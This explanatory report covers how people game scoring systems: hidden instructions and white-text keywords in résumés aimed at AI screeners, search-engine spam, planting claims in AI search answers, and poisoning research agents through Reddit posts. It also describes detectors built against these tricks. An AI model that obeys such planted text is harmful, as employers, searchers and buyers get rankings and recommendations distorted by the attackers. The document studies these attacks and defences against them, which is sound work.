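# Gaming and attacks on AI systems that decide who gets paid

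## Why people game a score that pays them

Employers, research funders, publishers and online platforms increasingly use software to score the people who want something from them, and some of those people have learned to write for the software. In 2025, a 23-year-old applying for an engineering job in Britain followed a tip from TikTok and added a line at the bottom of a résumé instructing any chatbot that processed the file to report that the candidate was exceptionally good. The line was in white text on a white page, so a person would not see it. The recruiter noticed it only after turning all the text black, and the applicant did not get the job.

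The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprinted New York Times article, covers both that case and a more successful one. It quotes a recent graduate who got one interview from about 60 ordinary applications, then six from about 30 that contained hidden text. If the text made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance roughly once in 200 tries. But reporters look for striking stories, and the two batches went out at different times, so the graduate's case is weak evidence of how well the trick works on average.

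The *assessor* is the person, ranking program or language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) that gives the score. The *payout* is what the assessed person gains from a good score, such as money, a job, traffic or a publication. *Gaming* means raising the score without raising the quality it should measure. An *attack* is gaming that deceives the assessor, for example with hidden text, invented facts or fake users.

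*Prompt injection* is text put in a document to change what a language model does when it reads it. *Instruction injection* gives the model an order, as the white line in the British résumé did. *Data injection* is hidden content, such as a list of skills, that the software counts as evidence of merit. People hid keywords in résumés before language models screened them. Schneier on Security's *Hacking AI Resume Screening with Text in a White Font* (2023) explained that simple pattern-matching programs count words that readers can't see, and Fortune (2024) reported that applicants were reviving the trick as AI screening spread.

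Someone who wants a better result can do better work. A programmer can learn the language that the job requires, and the score then rises because the quality did, which is why people pay based on scores. Gaming raises the score without improving the work. Someone can also send more entries without changing the quality or score of each one. This becomes *mass submission* when they send low-effort entries in bulk because any one might win. If an assessor wrongly passes 1% of worthless entries and its mistakes are independent, someone who sends a hundred has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

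Tailoring a job application can be hard to classify as improvement or gaming. Dartmouth's *The new arms race* (2025), an article about AI in job hunting, mentions job seekers who use chatbots to rephrase their work history and pull keywords out of job posts, and others who embed instructions for the screener. An applicant who knows Python and adds the word because the posting uses it becomes no better at programming, but the higher score is more accurate. Hidden keywords for skills the applicant lacks make the score less accurate, and these cases matter most to an assessor.

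### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law and Campbell's law are the two standard names for the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a stake in it. The economist Charles Goodhart, speaking about monetary targets at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, said that a statistical pattern that has held in the past tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He called this a throwaway remark, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*. The best-known wording is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997, quoted in FORRT's open scholarship glossary entry *Goodhart’s Law*: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) reports that the social scientist Donald Campbell noticed the problem independently, before Goodhart.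 Campbell's law holds that the more a social indicator counts in decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it should monitor. In a schools experiment in Texarkana around 1970, for example, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to items on the final test.

Goodhart's law now covers several different failures, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, sort by cause:

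- In the *regressional* variant the score equals quality plus random error, so the top of the ranking holds the lucky as well as the good. This happens even if nobody games.
- In the *extremal* variant a relationship that holds for ordinary entries breaks down for extreme ones.
- In the *causal* variant the assessor's own intervention breaks the link between score and quality.
- In the *adversarial* variant somebody with different aims works on the score. Campbell's law is closest to this one, and gaming for a payout belongs here.

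Disappointing winners can result from the regressional variant as well as the adversarial one, so a batch of them is not, by itself, evidence that anyone cheated. Manheim and Garrabrant also distinguish people who already had their own aims from people whose aims changed because of the reward. Their example of the latter is the (possibly apocryphal) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led some people to breed cobras. When a payout creates the motive, its size should matter, but neither law gives an amount.

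### When gaming pays

A simple condition gets closer to one. It is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning rather than an empirical finding. A person games when

**(rise in the chance of winning × payout) > (cost of the attempt + chance of discovery × loss on discovery)**

*The rise in the chance of winning* depends on the assessor and on who is trying. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two models rank pools of ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job. Some of the résumés had an added sentence of praise or a command to rank the candidate first. When all ten candidates were equally qualified and only one résumé carried praise, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved that résumé up 4.2 places on average, close to the 4.5 places it takes to move from the average position to first. GPT-4o-mini moved it up only 0.6 places for praise, but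 2.4 for a command. The effect can therefore be large, and it varies a lot between assessors. These figures are not a guide to what an applicant should expect today, because both models are well behind the best of late 2026 and the experiment measured ranks rather than job offers.

Gaming a score takes time, skill and a way to learn that the trick exists. It can also trouble the conscience, though much more for some people than for others. A London consultant who had added instructions to a résumé told the newspaper, referring to recruiters' own use of AI, "If it’s OK for them, then surely it’s OK for me." Many people would disagree, and they may be unwilling to do it for any payout on offer.

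*The expected penalty* is the chance of discovery times the loss. One recruiter in The Star's report finds hidden text almost every week and always rejects the candidate, while another said that some managers consider it a stroke of genius. Even certain rejection can be a weak deterrent, because the applicant loses only the chance they already had. For a $10,000 payout, rejection means an average loss of $2,000 for someone with a 20% chance, but only $100 for someone with a 1% chance.

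Weak applicants may also have more to gain. When DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked pools in which half the candidates had ten years of experience and half had five, a command in a single résumé raised a five-year candidate by 6.5 places and a ten-year candidate by 2.0, partly because the stronger candidate had less room to rise. So rejecting anyone who is caught tends to deter applicants the assessor would have chosen anyway, and does little to deter those who were unlikely to be chosen.

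### A worked example

The condition determines whether one person attacks. Attack volume (the number of attacks in a period) depends on how many people meet it, and therefore on how the costs vary across the population.

Suppose 1,000 applicants seek a payout of $10,000, and gaming raises an applicant's chance of winning by 2 percentage points. Gaming is then worth $200 before costs, or $150 after subtracting an expected penalty of $50. If the cost of the attempt is spread evenly across applicants from $0 to $1,000, the 150 applicants (15%) whose cost is below $150 will game the system.

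If the payout doubles, gaming is worth $400, less the same $50, so everyone with a cost below $350 games, which is 35% of applicants. If instead the payout stays at $10,000 and the costs shrink to a range of $0 to $200, there are five applicants at each dollar, and 750 of them, or 75%, fall below the $150 threshold. In this example, cutting costs to a fifth increases gaming far more than doubling the payout does.

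Doubling the payout more than doubles the gaming because the penalty stays at $50. People respond to the gain minus the penalty, which is $150 at the original payout and $350 at the doubled one, a factor of 2.3. Without any penalty, the share of people who game would exactly double, from 20% to 40%. The share also doubles, from 15% to 30%, if the penalty grows with the payout, because the gain minus the penalty then doubles from $150 to $300. The penalty grows this way when it consists only of losing a chance at the same job. With a fixed penalty, nobody games below a payout of $2,500 because the gain does not cover the $50.

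All of this depends on the even spread of costs. If every applicant had a cost of exactly $300, nobody would game at $10,000, and everybody would once the payout passed $17,500. If 100 applicants had no cost and the other 900 would never game at any payout, doubling the payout would change nothing. Raising the payout can therefore have any effect on gaming from none to a sudden jump, and only data can show which. A later section covers measured responses and the economic theory of contests.

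The example also holds the 2-point advantage fixed, which is probably wrong once gaming is common. Baxi and colleagues increased the number of equally qualified résumés that carried injected text and found the gains shrinking, to nearly nothing under DeepSeek-V3.2 once about 80% of the pool had it. There is only one first place, and a line that everyone includes distinguishes nobody. Suppose, as a rough translation, that the advantage falls in a straight line from 2 points when nobody games to zero when 80% do. Gaming then spreads only until the next person to join would just break even:

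| Payout | Range of costs | Share who game, fixed advantage | Share who game, shrinking advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $0–$1,000 | 15% | 12% |
| $20,000 | $0–$1,000 | 35% | 23% |
| $10,000 | $0–$200 | 75% | 33% |
| $20,000 | $0–$200 | 100% | 50% |

Crowding reduces gaming most where gaming is cheap. With crowding, doubling the payout no longer quite doubles gaming in the first pair of rows. But cheap gaming still nearly triples the share who game at the original payout.

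Estimates of the actual share of résumés with hidden text differ widely. ManpowerGroup, the largest staffing firm in the United States, detects it in roughly 10% of the résumés it scans with AI, according to The Star, which is close to the lowest figure in the table. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés from the recruiting-software firm hireEZ and flagged 2,030, about 1%. Part of the gap may arise because the hireEZ study tried to exclude harmless hidden text, such as template leftovers. On the example's original scale of costs, 1% would mean that the trick is worth only about $10 after the penalty. It seems more likely that most applicants either don't know about the trick or won't use it, so their costs are far above the example's range. At 1%, crowding is also negligible, and the few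 who do try it are in the situation where Baxi and colleagues found the largest gains.

Among résumés from one hireEZ product, the share containing an attack fell from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. The estimated number of such résumés per month still rose, because total applications grew faster than the share fell. Share and volume need to be kept separate because the share is a better guide to how tempting the attack is, and the volume to how much work it makes for the assessor.

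Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection made it easier for applicants to adopt in 2024, that fear of discovery then made them more cautious, and that high stakes help explain why candidates for executive posts used it at above-average rates. They tested none of these explanations, and the third is especially doubtful because entry-level candidates also had above-average rates.

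### What AI changes

AI makes it easier for entrants to produce something that looks serious. Many institutions never set a limit on entries because the effort of writing one kept the numbers down. *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, a compilation by the Princeton computer scientist Narayanan with evidence up to August 2026, covers 50 kinds of submission where this check has weakened or may weaken, including job applications, grant proposals, academic papers, insurance claims and letters to elected officials. The evidence is uneven, and Narayanan grades it and marks the claims that come from interested parties. In one of the more concrete examples, reported by a sales magazine, the time to draft a sales email at a California security firm fell from 15 minutes to 45 seconds.

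A cut like that also encourages mass submission, by the same arithmetic that governs gaming. At $40 an hour, 15 minutes of writing costs $10, so an entry for a $10,000 payout is worth sending if it has at least a one in 1,000 chance of winning. If the writing takes 45 seconds, it costs 50 cents, and a one in 20,000 chance is enough. The number of entries can therefore grow even if everyone is honest. Each extra entry lowers everyone else's chance and takes up the assessor's time, losses that don't fall on the sender.

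Effort was also a signal. Fahn and Li, writing about AI-generated work inside companies, observe that length, polish and coherence used to be imperfect but informative signs that somebody had tried. An assessor could rely on them without checking the substance. When polish takes no effort, a high score for it carries little information about the person. Studies of cover letters, covered in the section on résumés, have measured this loss directly.

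Thousands of companies can use the same software to screen applicants, and it behaves in much the same way at each one, so a trick that works at one company will probably work at others. Human recruiters differ, so a trick that charms one may annoy the next, and what an applicant learns about one recruiter is of little use with another. Greenhouse, a hiring platform that handles some 300 million applications a year for thousands of companies, estimated that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick. At that rate, about three million résumés a year would contain one.

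This lowers each applicant's cost of finding a weakness. Suppose it takes $5,000 of work to discover what fools a particular screener. No single applicant would pay that for a $150 advantage, but 1,000 applicants could split the cost for $5 each, and once somebody posts the method on TikTok or Reddit, the next user pays almost nothing. The graduate with six interviews did not have to write the hidden text, because ChatGPT suggested several versions on request. In the worked example's table, this is the move from the first row to the third.

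The evidence so far fits applicants sharing recipes better than it fits applicants carefully studying any one screener. Zhang and colleagues found no hidden text that was computer-optimised against a particular model. The instructions they found were readable and generic, and more than 90% of the hidden content was data injection, mostly lists of skills, which would also have worked on the keyword software of 2019. In their longer-running dataset, the share of résumés with hidden content was between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and was back at 0.67% by the second half of 2025, about the same as before ChatGPT's launch in 2022.

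Sharing a screener also helps defenders, because a fix reaches every company that uses it. hireEZ has built the study's two detectors into its products, and the cheaper one costs about a hundredth of a cent per résumé. It looks for text that software can extract but a person can't see, so it doesn't catch applicants who list invented skills in visible text.

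## Search engine spam, from keyword stuffing to AI answers

Web search is the longest-running case of people trying to fool a shared assessor. A search engine scores web pages against a query and lists the best-scoring ones first. Site owners can turn the resulting traffic into sales or advertising income, but traffic falls steeply down the list. *Fashion Crimes* (Moore, Leontiadis and Christin, 2011), a study of spam in searches for trending topics, uses an earlier experiment in which 43% of users clicked the first result, 17% clicked the second, and almost nobody went past the first page. At those rates, a page that moves from second place to first gets about two and a half times as many visitors, even if its content stays the same.

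*Search engine optimisation* (SEO) is the practice of raising a page's rank in search results. Some SEO also helps searchers, since a page that loads quickly and uses the words people search for is easier to find and read. *Web spam* raises a page's rank without helping searchers.

### Words, then links

Search engines in the 1990s judged pages mostly by their text, and counted a page as relevant if it often used the words of the query. Page owners exploited this by *keyword stuffing*, which means repeating likely search terms, sometimes hidden in the same colour as the background, a trick that job applicants later used. This took a few minutes of typing. Engines could limit the credit they gave for repetition, but as long as they scored a page on its own words, the page's owner controlled everything they measured.

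Links come from other people's pages, so they looked harder to fake. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Web Spam Taxonomy*, distinguish a page's *relevance*, meaning how closely its text matches the query, from its *importance*, meaning its general popularity, which an engine often infers from links. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google in 1998, measured importance with a formula called PageRank:

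**PR(p) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(q₁)/L(q₁) + PR(q₂)/L(q₂) + …]**

Here q₁, q₂ and so on are the pages that link to page p, L(q) is the number of links on page q, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. If every page contains at least one link, the average score is 1. The formula describes a surfer who follows a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's score is proportional to how often the surfer lands on it.

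A page that nobody links to scores 0.15. Suppose its owner buys a link from a newspaper page that scores 500 and has 50 outgoing links. The formula doesn't account for why a link was made, so the purchase adds 0.85 × 500/50 = 8.5 points and raises the score to 8.65, nearly 58 times what it was.

An owner can also raise a page's score without a newspaper link by building a *link farm*, a set of worthless pages that exist only to link to a target. If 1,000 new pages, each with a score of 0.15, link only to the target, they add 0.85 × 0.15 × 1,000 = 127.5 points. If the target then links back to all of them, most of the score it passes to them returns, and its total rises to about 460. The cost is hosting, which Moore and colleagues estimated at $21,700 a month for 193 ad-filled sites that linked to each other so tightly that one operator or group probably ran them.

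In 2004 Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and a colleague proposed TrustRank, a defence that starts from sites checked by hand and passes credit only along links leading out from them. A link farm that no trusted site links to therefore gains almost nothing. Such defences push spammers back to seeking links from real sites, which are harder to get.

In February 2011 *The New York Times* reported that J.C. Penney, a large American department store chain, had held the top place on Google for months for searches such as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". An expert the paper consulted found some 2,000 pages with links to the store, many on sites that had nothing to do with clothes or furniture. The scheme had lasted through the Christmas season on some of the most valuable queries in retail, and Google acted only after the newspaper asked about it. Google then demoted the store by hand, and within hours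 the store fell from first to around 70th for some queries. J.C. Penney denied any knowledge of the links and dismissed its search consultants.

### Panda, Penguin and mass-produced pages

A page could pass both the text and link tests without being worth reading. By 2010 companies known as content farms were paying freelancers a few dollars an article to cover whatever people searched for, and other sites copied text and surrounded it with advertisements. On 24 February 2011 Google announced a ranking change, later known as Panda, designed to estimate the quality of whole sites. It lowered the rankings of sites that copied content or added little.

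Moore and colleagues were collecting search results when Google made the change. Beforehand, ad-filled sites held 3.1% of Google's top-ten results for trending topics. A month later, their share had settled at 0.47%. Their share on Yahoo, which by then showed results from Microsoft's Bing, also fell, from 2.0% to 0.56%. Google's change should not have affected Yahoo, so part of Google's drop may have had another cause. The difference between the engines is clearer in estimated visits to these sites, which fell by 47% from Google but rose by 11% from Yahoo and Bing. The sites' estimated income fell from $106,000 a month to $74,000.

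The study also raised the possibility that spammers who lost their advertising business and did not fear arrest could switch to the more harmful business of selling fake antivirus software. It estimated that an ad-filled site earned about 2 cents a visit, while a site that frightened visitors into buying the fake software earned about $1.25. Both kinds of site did well on the same sort of search term.

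Penguin followed in April 2012 and demoted sites that used bought links and keyword stuffing. Google estimated that it noticeably affected about 3% of English-language queries. Bad links could now lower a site's ranking, so a firm could try to hurt a competitor by pointing bad links at its site. Later that year, Google gave site owners a tool for disowning links, and in 2016 it changed Penguin to mostly ignore spam links instead of demoting the site they pointed to. This protects innocent sites, but a buyer whose links Google ignores loses only what they paid for them.

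Language models then cut the cost of a content farm article from a few dollars to cents. In March 2024 Google replaced its old rule against automatically generated text with one against "scaled content abuse", meaning many pages made mainly to manipulate rankings, whether software or people wrote them. The new rule depends on why the pages were made, which is harder to observe than repeated keywords or links.

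The 2024 rules also cover parasite SEO, in which an outsider publishes on a well-regarded site to take advantage of its reputation. Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* calls a European Commission investigation into the policy misguided and points out that a German court had dismissed a similar claim. Google is defending itself, and some of the sites that lose from the policy are publishers that rent out space for income. Because spammers can pay honest sites for space, it is hard to design a demotion that affects only spammers.

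### Does spam follow the money?

If payouts drive gaming, spam should be more common where a visitor is worth more. *Improving Cloaking Detection Using Search Query Popularity and Monetizability*, a 2006 paper by Microsoft researchers Chellapilla and Chickering, looked for *cloaking*, in which a site gives the search engine one page and human visitors another. It compared the 5,000 most popular queries on Microsoft's search engine with the 5,000 that earned the most from advertising. Only 17% of the queries were on both lists.

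The researchers downloaded suspicious pages four times, twice posing as a search engine and twice as an ordinary browser. A page that changed more between the two disguises than between two visits in the same disguise was probably cloaking. They then labelled samples by hand and found that 98.5% of the flagged pages were spam on the high-earning queries and 73.1% on the popular ones. The paper's summary gives these two figures, but they reflect the test's accuracy as much as the amount of spam. A better comparison is the estimated share of all results that were cloaked spam: 9.7% for the high-earning queries and 6.0% for the popular ones.

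Moore and colleagues found the opposite pattern five years later. Malicious software appeared somewhere in the results for 30% of trending search terms whose advertisements cost under 10 cents a click, compared with 8.8% of terms whose advertisements cost over $1. Malware sellers don't earn more from expensive advertisements, so they have no reason to favor those terms. Ad-filled sites do earn more from them, but their share of the top ten results was still 0.9 percentage points lower for each extra dollar in the price, about 13% of the average rate. More popular terms also had less of both kinds of abuse.

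The two results are compatible if a high payout brings more attempts but a lower chance of success. Honest companies compete hard for an expensive search term, and the search engine has more reason to keep spam out of the results. Chellapilla and Chickering examined the first 200 results, and failed attempts accumulate in the lower ones, while the advertising analysis in the later study covered only the first ten. Neither study observed attempts directly, and trending news is a different market from steady shopping queries, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. Because it is plausible, an assessor can't infer attack volume from the spam that gets through.

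Product reviews are a good place to look for commercial spam because many review pages carry *affiliate links*, which earn the page's owner a commission when a reader clicks through and buys. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) ran 7,392 queries like "best headphones" repeatedly for a year and saved the top 20 results each time. Affiliate links appeared on 29% of the pages from Google (accessed through the privacy service Startpage), 42% from Bing and 41% from DuckDuckGo, compared with 2.35% of pages in a large collection of popular web pages.

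Most of that gap comes from the queries. People who search for the best headphones want reviews, and reviews carry affiliate links. The team also ran the queries through a simple research engine that only matches text, and 18% of its results had affiliate links. But only 39% of its results were reviews, compared with 54% for Google and 59% for Bing. Dividing the affiliate share by the review share gives 0.46 for the research engine, 0.54 for Google and 0.71 for Bing. By this rough measure, Google favoured affiliate pages only a little more than plain text matching did, and Bing favoured them a lot more.

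Within the commercial results, higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links on average and more repetitive text. Affiliate links are not spam in themselves, and some careful reviewers depend on them for income. Of the sites that appeared most often, the team classed 4 of 45 on Google and 14 of 62 on Bing as spam. The study can show that pages built to earn money rank well, but not how much more spam a larger commission would bring, because it did not compare products with high and low commissions.

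### Contests between authors

Economists ask how authors respond to a ranking, which is easier to study in a contest than on the open web. Moshe Tennenholtz, Oren Kurland and colleagues have run such contests since the 2010s. *CSP* (2025), which presents a simulator for them, describes the usual design. Several authors each start with a document and a query. They don't know the ranking formula. In every round they edit their documents, then see the new ranking and can read what the others wrote.

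In the early contests, where students wrote short plain-text documents, authors who ranked low tended to copy the winner. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) explains why this is sensible. Suppose the score is *single-peaked*, meaning that using a search term more often helps up to a point and then hurts because the document looks stuffed. An author who doesn't know where the peak is can still tell that last round's winner was closest to it. Copying the winner limits the worst mistake the author could make, while trying something new might move the document further from the peak. If everyone reasons this way, copying is an equilibrium. Keeping the formula secret therefore doesn't prevent imitation as long as the rankings are public.

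*A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports the same copying in contests between people, between people and software agents, and between agents alone. The documents grow more alike, so a searcher who opens three results may find the same answer in each.

The contest participants were students, not web publishers, but *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) found some of the same patterns of change in the history of real pages that ranked highly for a set of test queries. The researchers had no direct evidence that the pages' owners were trying to rank for those queries, so the similarity supports the contest findings but does not confirm them.

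Language models have since taken over the authors' role. In earlier work by Bardas and colleagues, a model with a few examples in its instructions did about as well as human authors at raising a document's rank in a single round. *RLRF* (2025) trained models by trial and error on the ranker's responses, and these agents beat the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues looked for this kind of patient study of one assessor in résumés and did not find it. It no longer requires a patient person, because software can play thousands of practice rounds against a ranker.

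Using a language model as the ranker creates another way to game search results. *A Multi-Agent Perspective* cites experiments in which such rankers favoured text written by a language model. If that preference holds in a live system, an owner can raise a page's rank by having a chatbot rephrase it, even if the page was already fine. Human authors would then have a reason to do the same to keep their places.

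These contests are more useful for understanding SEO than fraud. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) follows earlier work in studying edits that don't make a document worse. The contests provide good evidence that authors converge on whatever a ranker rewards, but only weak evidence about how much worse the results become when authors are willing to lie.

### Planting claims in AI answers

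A growing share of searches now end in an answer that a language model writes from pages the search engine finds. Google shows these answers above its ordinary results, where they are called AI Overviews, and in a chat-like service called AI Mode. A company can now profit without ranking first if the model reads a page that praises its product and repeats the praise. Marketers call the work of getting a product into these answers *generative engine optimisation*, or GEO.

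Early laboratory studies showed that added text could change which product a model recommends. Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, gave a model a catalogue of invented coffee machines and added a computer-optimised string of text to one machine's description. A machine that the model had rarely recommended became its top choice. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, manipulated the live services Bing and Perplexity with readable text on web pages. They also found that each seller gains by attacking, but when all of them do it, the answers get worse for everyone. The systems tested are now at least two years old, and their successors may respond differently.

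Later field tests needed no technical skill. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, got ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews to repeat invented claims about Germain's talent for eating hot dogs, according to Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Southern (October 2026) described a more systematic trial in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*. Researchers posted about a made-up concept on sites that AI search tools often cite, and four tools cited it within a week. Their posts on other topics mostly had no effect.

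That difference probably has the same cause as the pattern in trending search terms. Nobody else has written about an invented concept or about journalists' hot dog records, so the planted page is all the model can find. A company that wants its credit card recommended has to outweigh thousands of existing pages. Tests with invented subjects show that models will accept an unsupported claim, but these tests overstate how easily a seller could take over the recommendations in a crowded market.

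Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) investigates the Chinese business of getting brands into AI answers. It describes a March 2026 exposé in which AI services recommended a smart bracelet that did not exist. A typical agency picks the AI services and questions that matter to a client, writes articles to match, and places them on sites the AI services draw on. It asks the questions before and after, and considers the job done when the brand appears in the answer. The business continued after the exposé. More people learned of it, and agencies switched to sales terms like "source management".

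The paper's account of who buys is one of the few pieces of evidence on payouts in this market. An industry figure told the paper that the keenest customers are small and new brands that can't afford large advertising campaigns, and makers of health products, therapy devices and cosmetics, where margins are high and standards are loose. This is an insider's impression rather than a measurement, but it fits a market in which both the gain per sale and the chance of success matter.

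Spammers plant much of their text on sites that neither they nor the search company own. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reported that sellers of peptides had been spamming a Reddit forum for "biohackers" to influence both services. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) studied this method against AI agents that write reports from many sources. The attack works only if the post stays up long enough for a search engine to pick it up, so the researchers made the text resemble an ordinary user's opinion, which may also help it get past moderators. After a draft of the paper became public, some Reddit forums saw similar attacks and had to change how they moderate.

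Google has responded with rules and more frequent clean-ups. It extended its spam policy to AI Overviews and AI Mode in May 2026, according to Corbeels (2026) in *Google AI Spam Policy*. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cites Cornell Tech research on why the manipulation is hard to stop at its source. Google can demote a spammer's own site, but it can't demote all of Reddit over one planted comment.

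*Google Search Spam Updates Use AI To Find AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google said at an event in Europe in autumn 2026 that it was releasing more spam updates because there was so much more new content, and that it was using AI to catch more of the spam. This explanation does not show whether the share of spam among new pages has risen.

One popular tactic is for a company to publish a "best of" list and put itself first. Asked about such lists in an interview, John Mueller of Google said the systems would eventually catch up (Schwartz, 2026, *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*). The consultant Lily Ray tested how well the tactic works on 100 queries about business software. Of the Google AI answers that cited such a list, 83% did not recommend the company that published it, so some companies' lists helped Google recommend their rivals (Rijo, 2026, *Google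 AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*).

The test has no comparison group, so the figure does not prove that the lists fail. A small firm that appears in 17% of such answers may have appeared in 2% before. Rijo also points out that Ray has a commercial interest, selling help to companies that Google has penalised.

### Why search survived, and whether it got worse

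People have attacked search rankings for money for almost 30 years, yet billions of people still use search, partly because modern rankings combine many signals. The owner of the link farm with a score of 460 still needs text that matches the query, a site that looks trustworthy and visitors who stay. Each signal can be faked, but the effort adds up. Keeping the ranking method secret makes page authors spend time on experiments, but the protection is limited because they can learn from the rankings themselves.

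Constant revision then limits how long those experiments stay profitable. Rijo counts four Google spam updates in 2026 and puts the latest cycle at 37 days. Suppose a spam site costs $5,000 to build and earns $100 a day. It needs 50 days to break even, so an update every 37 days makes it a losing investment. If AI cuts the building cost to $500, the site breaks even after five days and is profitable under the same schedule. Some of the increase in update frequency therefore only offsets the lower cost of building spam sites.

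Demotion works best against those with something to lose. Falling to 70th place cost J.C. Penney far more than the links could have. A spammer with a new domain name, like a weak job applicant, has almost nothing to lose. Because new sites lack standing, some spammers take over old ones. Bevendorff and colleagues found spam domains that had probably been legitimate sites before somebody sold or hijacked them.

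Users also do some of the checking. A searcher who opens a useless page goes back and tries the next one, which is evidence that the first page was poor. Pandu Nayak, a Google vice-president, testified in the American antitrust trial in 2023 that a ranking system called Navboost learns from users' clicks. Spammers can fake clicks, but they have to imitate crowds of real people. Mistakes in search also do little harm. A bad result wastes a few seconds and Google can remove it the next day, whereas an employer or a funder may not find out for months that money went to the wrong person. AI answers weaken users' checking, because the reader sees one finished reply, may never open a source, and has little reason to notice that a claim came from the seller.

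Many people who work with search believe its results have become worse. The headline of Confino (2024), *It's the worst quality results on Google I've seen*, quotes an executive with 14 years in the business. Bevendorff and colleagues found more mixed evidence. Google's updates removed many spam sites, though some came back between updates. Over the year of the study, affiliate spam in Google's results fell somewhat, and Bing cut the number of affiliate links on its most link-heavy pages by almost 70%. But the pages returned by all the engines became more repetitive in their vocabulary, which the team reads as a sign of falling quality.

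The study covered only one year, so it can't settle a claim about 14 years, and it ended in September 2023, before most of the surge in machine-written pages. For product searches in that period, the evidence fits a long stalemate better than a collapse, with Google working continually to keep up with spammers.

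## Résumés written for screening software

Screening software scores text that the applicant controls. A PDF résumé stores the colour, size and position of each piece of text, but the programs that extract the words usually discard this formatting. White text on a white page, or text too small to read, therefore reaches the screening software as ordinary text.

*White fonting*, the old trick of copying keywords from the job posting into a résumé in white text, takes advantage of this. Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic of ManpowerGroup said that the trick works but guessed that it might account for only 10% or 15% of the variation between accepted and rejected résumés (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Job seekers are using tricks like the 'white font' hack*).

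Language models usually receive the same extracted text, so applicants can hide instructions to the model in place of keywords. Most applicants who hide text still use keywords.

### How hireEZ looked for hidden text

The best evidence on real applicants comes from Zhang and colleagues, who studied two sets of résumés from hireEZ. One has 83,277 résumés that passed through a job-matching product between July 2024 and November 2025. The other has 113,405 résumés from the systems where employers store applications, and covers July 2019 to December 2025. hireEZ has a commercial interest in the subject because in November 2025 it announced a product that detects résumé manipulation (hireEZ, 2025).

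The *Hybrid Cascade Detector*, one of the team's two detectors for hidden text, first applies rules that need little computation. They flag text smaller than 4 points, text that nearly matches its background, and text that leaves almost no mark when the page is drawn. About 2% of résumés contain something suspicious. A language model then classifies only the suspicious excerpts, each as either an attempt to influence the screening or an accident, such as a leftover watermark.

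The *Visual Discrepancy Analyzer* turns every page into an image. It then gives a model the images and the extracted text, and prompts it to find text that isn't visible in the images. This can catch hiding methods that nobody wrote a rule for, but the model sometimes labels clearly visible text as hidden.

Both detectors successfully processed 62,029 résumés, and the researchers checked samples of the results by hand:

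| Which detector flagged it | Résumés | Checked by hand | Real attempts among those checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 517 | 100 | 100% |
| Only the rule-based detector | 276 | 100 | 60% |
| Only the image-based detector | 85 | 85 | 48% |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0% |

These checks imply that 86% of the rule-based detector's flags were right, compared with 93% of the image-based detector's. But the image-based detector took 25 seconds and cost 1.3 cents per résumé, while the rule-based one took 1.35 seconds and cost a hundredth of a cent. Scanning every résumé would have cost about $2,680 with the image-based detector and $20 with the rule-based one, so the team used the rule-based one for its main results.

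General-purpose detectors of prompt injection did badly in a test on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. Two of them found 7 and 5 of the 100, and a third found 87, but only by flagging nearly every résumé. The test favoured the study's own two detectors, because both had already caught all 100 of the positive cases. Even so, the failure of the general-purpose tools makes sense, because most of them look for commands, and a hidden list of skills reads just like a visible one once software has extracted it.

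### How common it is, and whether it is growing

The rule-based detector flagged 1.19% of résumés in the recent dataset and 0.91% in the longer one. The paper calls these figures lower bounds because the detector may miss some cases. But about 14% of the flags are wrong, so the figures could also be too high. A hand check of 100 unflagged résumés found no missed cases, which is compatible with a miss in up to about 3% of unflagged résumés. That would mean some 1,800 missed cases among the 61,151, compared with roughly 700 real ones that the detectors found. The true share is probably close to 1%, but the study can't rule out 4%.

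Besides lists of skills, applicants hid work history, certifications and job requirements copied from the posting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that hiding such data works more reliably than giving the model a command. Many screening systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education. A crude command may be lost in this step, but an extra skill goes into the skills field, which the system uses to assess the applicant.

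Duke University's press release, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), states that the numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. The paper's text does not include this figure. It probably comes from the paper's chart of monthly counts, which were estimated by multiplying the share of flagged résumés by the number of résumés the product handled.

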